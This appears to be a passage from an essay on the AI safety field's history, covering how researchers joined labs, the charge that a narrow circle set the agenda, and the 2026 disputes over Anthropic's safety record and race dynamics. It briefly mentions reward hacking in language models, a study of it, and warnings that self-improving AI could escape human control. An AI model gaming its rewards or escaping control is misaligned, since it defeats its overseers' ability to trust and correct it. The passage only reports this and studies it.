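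Some people also joined labs directly from funders, without taking any of the four routes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining the grantmaker in 2019 to examine the beliefs about AI that guided its spending, and leaving in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

The labs' demand for reinforcement learning skills explains a different part of the table. DeepMind hired Hutter's associates for general research as well as for safety, so it would probably have wanted Leike and Everitt whatever they thought about AI risk. Saunders and Sastry had trained Atari agents before they went to OpenAI. This demand explains less about the hiring of Krakovna, who was a statistician, and very little about the hiring of the governance researchers. It also doesn't explain why someone with a choice of jobs chose safety.

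The timing of the AI boom also mattered. Burden et al. say that *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning together drew talent and funding to the field. Of the two, only the book came from FHI. Before about 2015, labs had almost no safety jobs to offer, whatever a researcher's training.

Friendship is the hardest explanation to separate from the routes, because much of what people gained from workshops and meetups was friends. At least four people joined a lab where they already knew someone on a related team. Everitt and Mikulik knew Leike before they joined DeepMind. Saunders joined OpenAI after Sastry, and Leung joined after Brundage.

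This pattern doesn't prove that friends arranged the jobs, because in a field of perhaps a few dozen people, almost any new hire would have known somebody at the lab. Hiring records that included the names of rejected applicants would be better evidence. If applicants with the same publications did equally well without such contacts, the routes would look much less important.

The explanations also seem to apply at different stages. Krakovna may have become interested in the subject because of LessWrong, but DeepMind had a safety job to offer her because of the boom.

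### Did a narrow circle set the agenda?

Some critics think a small community had too much influence on what counts as AI safety. They usually target effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others and that overlaps with the circles around LessWrong and FHI. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, the journalist Shultz (2026) objects that Anthropic's stock market listing has made many effective altruists on its staff very rich. The philosopher Émile Torres campaigns against what Torres regards as a single bundle of ideologies, including effective altruism and rationalism.

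There is evidence that the circle was narrow. Leike, Everitt and Filan came from the same department, and many of the people thanked in the 2016 survey were also on the guest list in Puerto Rico. People in such a group tend to read the same books and may not notice what they all leave out.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes the objection more specific. It compares the definitions of three of the five problems with failures of AI systems in real use. The 2016 survey sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. The later paper finds that these categories describe part of what happens, but that a full account must also include the organisations and people around the system. For example, a hospital may buy a program for patients unlike those in its training data, and give staff no time to question its advice. An engineer could call this distributional shift,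 but a better algorithm might not be the best remedy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed privacy, fairness, security and the economic effects of AI as urgent, but took accidents as its subject. This is a better defence of the paper against the charge of narrowness than it is of the field, because labs could still have built their safety teams around a list that left out much of the harm people were already suffering.

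The citations also weaken the claim that one circle set the whole agenda, since safe exploration and distributional shift came from mainstream research. A concern can be correct even if few people held it at first. Reward hacking has since appeared in many ordinary systems, including language models whose developers did not design them to cheat. This supports the circle's choice of that problem, but it doesn't show whether the circle was right to pass over others.

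Members of the circle also disagree about the labs. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic from November 2026. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Krakovna, signed it too, as did Krueger and Irving. Irving had led safety research at two labs and is now chief scientist of Resolution.

### Do safety staff lend cover to a race?

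The statement is one sign of a more serious criticism, that safety researchers make a dangerous race look responsible. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The listing raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by 24 November the statement had over 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

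Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' three main charges. They accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, of dropping its promises in February 2026 to pause development on its own if the risks became too high, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The wide range of signatories isn't strong evidence that the charges are true, because some of them want AI built as fast as possible and presumably object to something different from what worries Soares. The dropped promises matter more, because a safety team's work can only hold back a release if the company is willing to act on it. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a leaked bill drafted by the company was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others.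 He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, makes a related case from experience in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh does not doubt that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but argues that people who think their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to accept compromises on safety. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable models at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

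Others have described the pressure more directly. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who left in February 2026, as saying that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned. He said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, but they have seen things that outsiders haven't.

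Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if one of the other companies builds superintelligence first, and 10% if the careful company does. If the careful company enters the race and has a one in four chance of winning, the overall risk is

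0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

That is better than 20%, but a new competitor may make everyone hurry. If its entry multiplies all the risks by more than about 1.14, the world would have been safer without it.

The same calculation shows why Zarkesh is worried. Doubling the careful company's chance of winning to one in two lowers the total risk to 15%, so staying ahead looks like a duty. But if the company doubles its chance by cutting corners, and its own risk rises from 10% to 15%, the total returns to 17.5% and the extra speed has not reduced the risk. Nobody can measure these quantities, so people who share the same values can still disagree about whether to join.

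Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he has no confident answer about whether it is right to build such a technology because one can do it more safely than others. He argues that anyone who does build it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, private doubts and good research are not enough unless the company also presses hard for everyone to stop. Amodei went some way towards this at Davos, where he said that AI was advancing too quickly and called for regulation to make the leading companies slow down.

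Individual researchers can also reply that some useful work is only possible inside a lab. Hubinger's team, for example, used Anthropic's real training tasks in its study of reward hacking. The results are public, so other developers can use them. Insiders can also leave and describe what they saw, as Saunders did before the US Senate.

This argument is strongest when the research needs access that no outsider has, the company publishes the findings, and the researcher is free to criticise. It is weak for someone who mainly makes the product more reliable and therefore easier to sell, a problem that also comes up in the dispute over RLHF. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He thinks the company looks good if its present methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for every developer if they can't.
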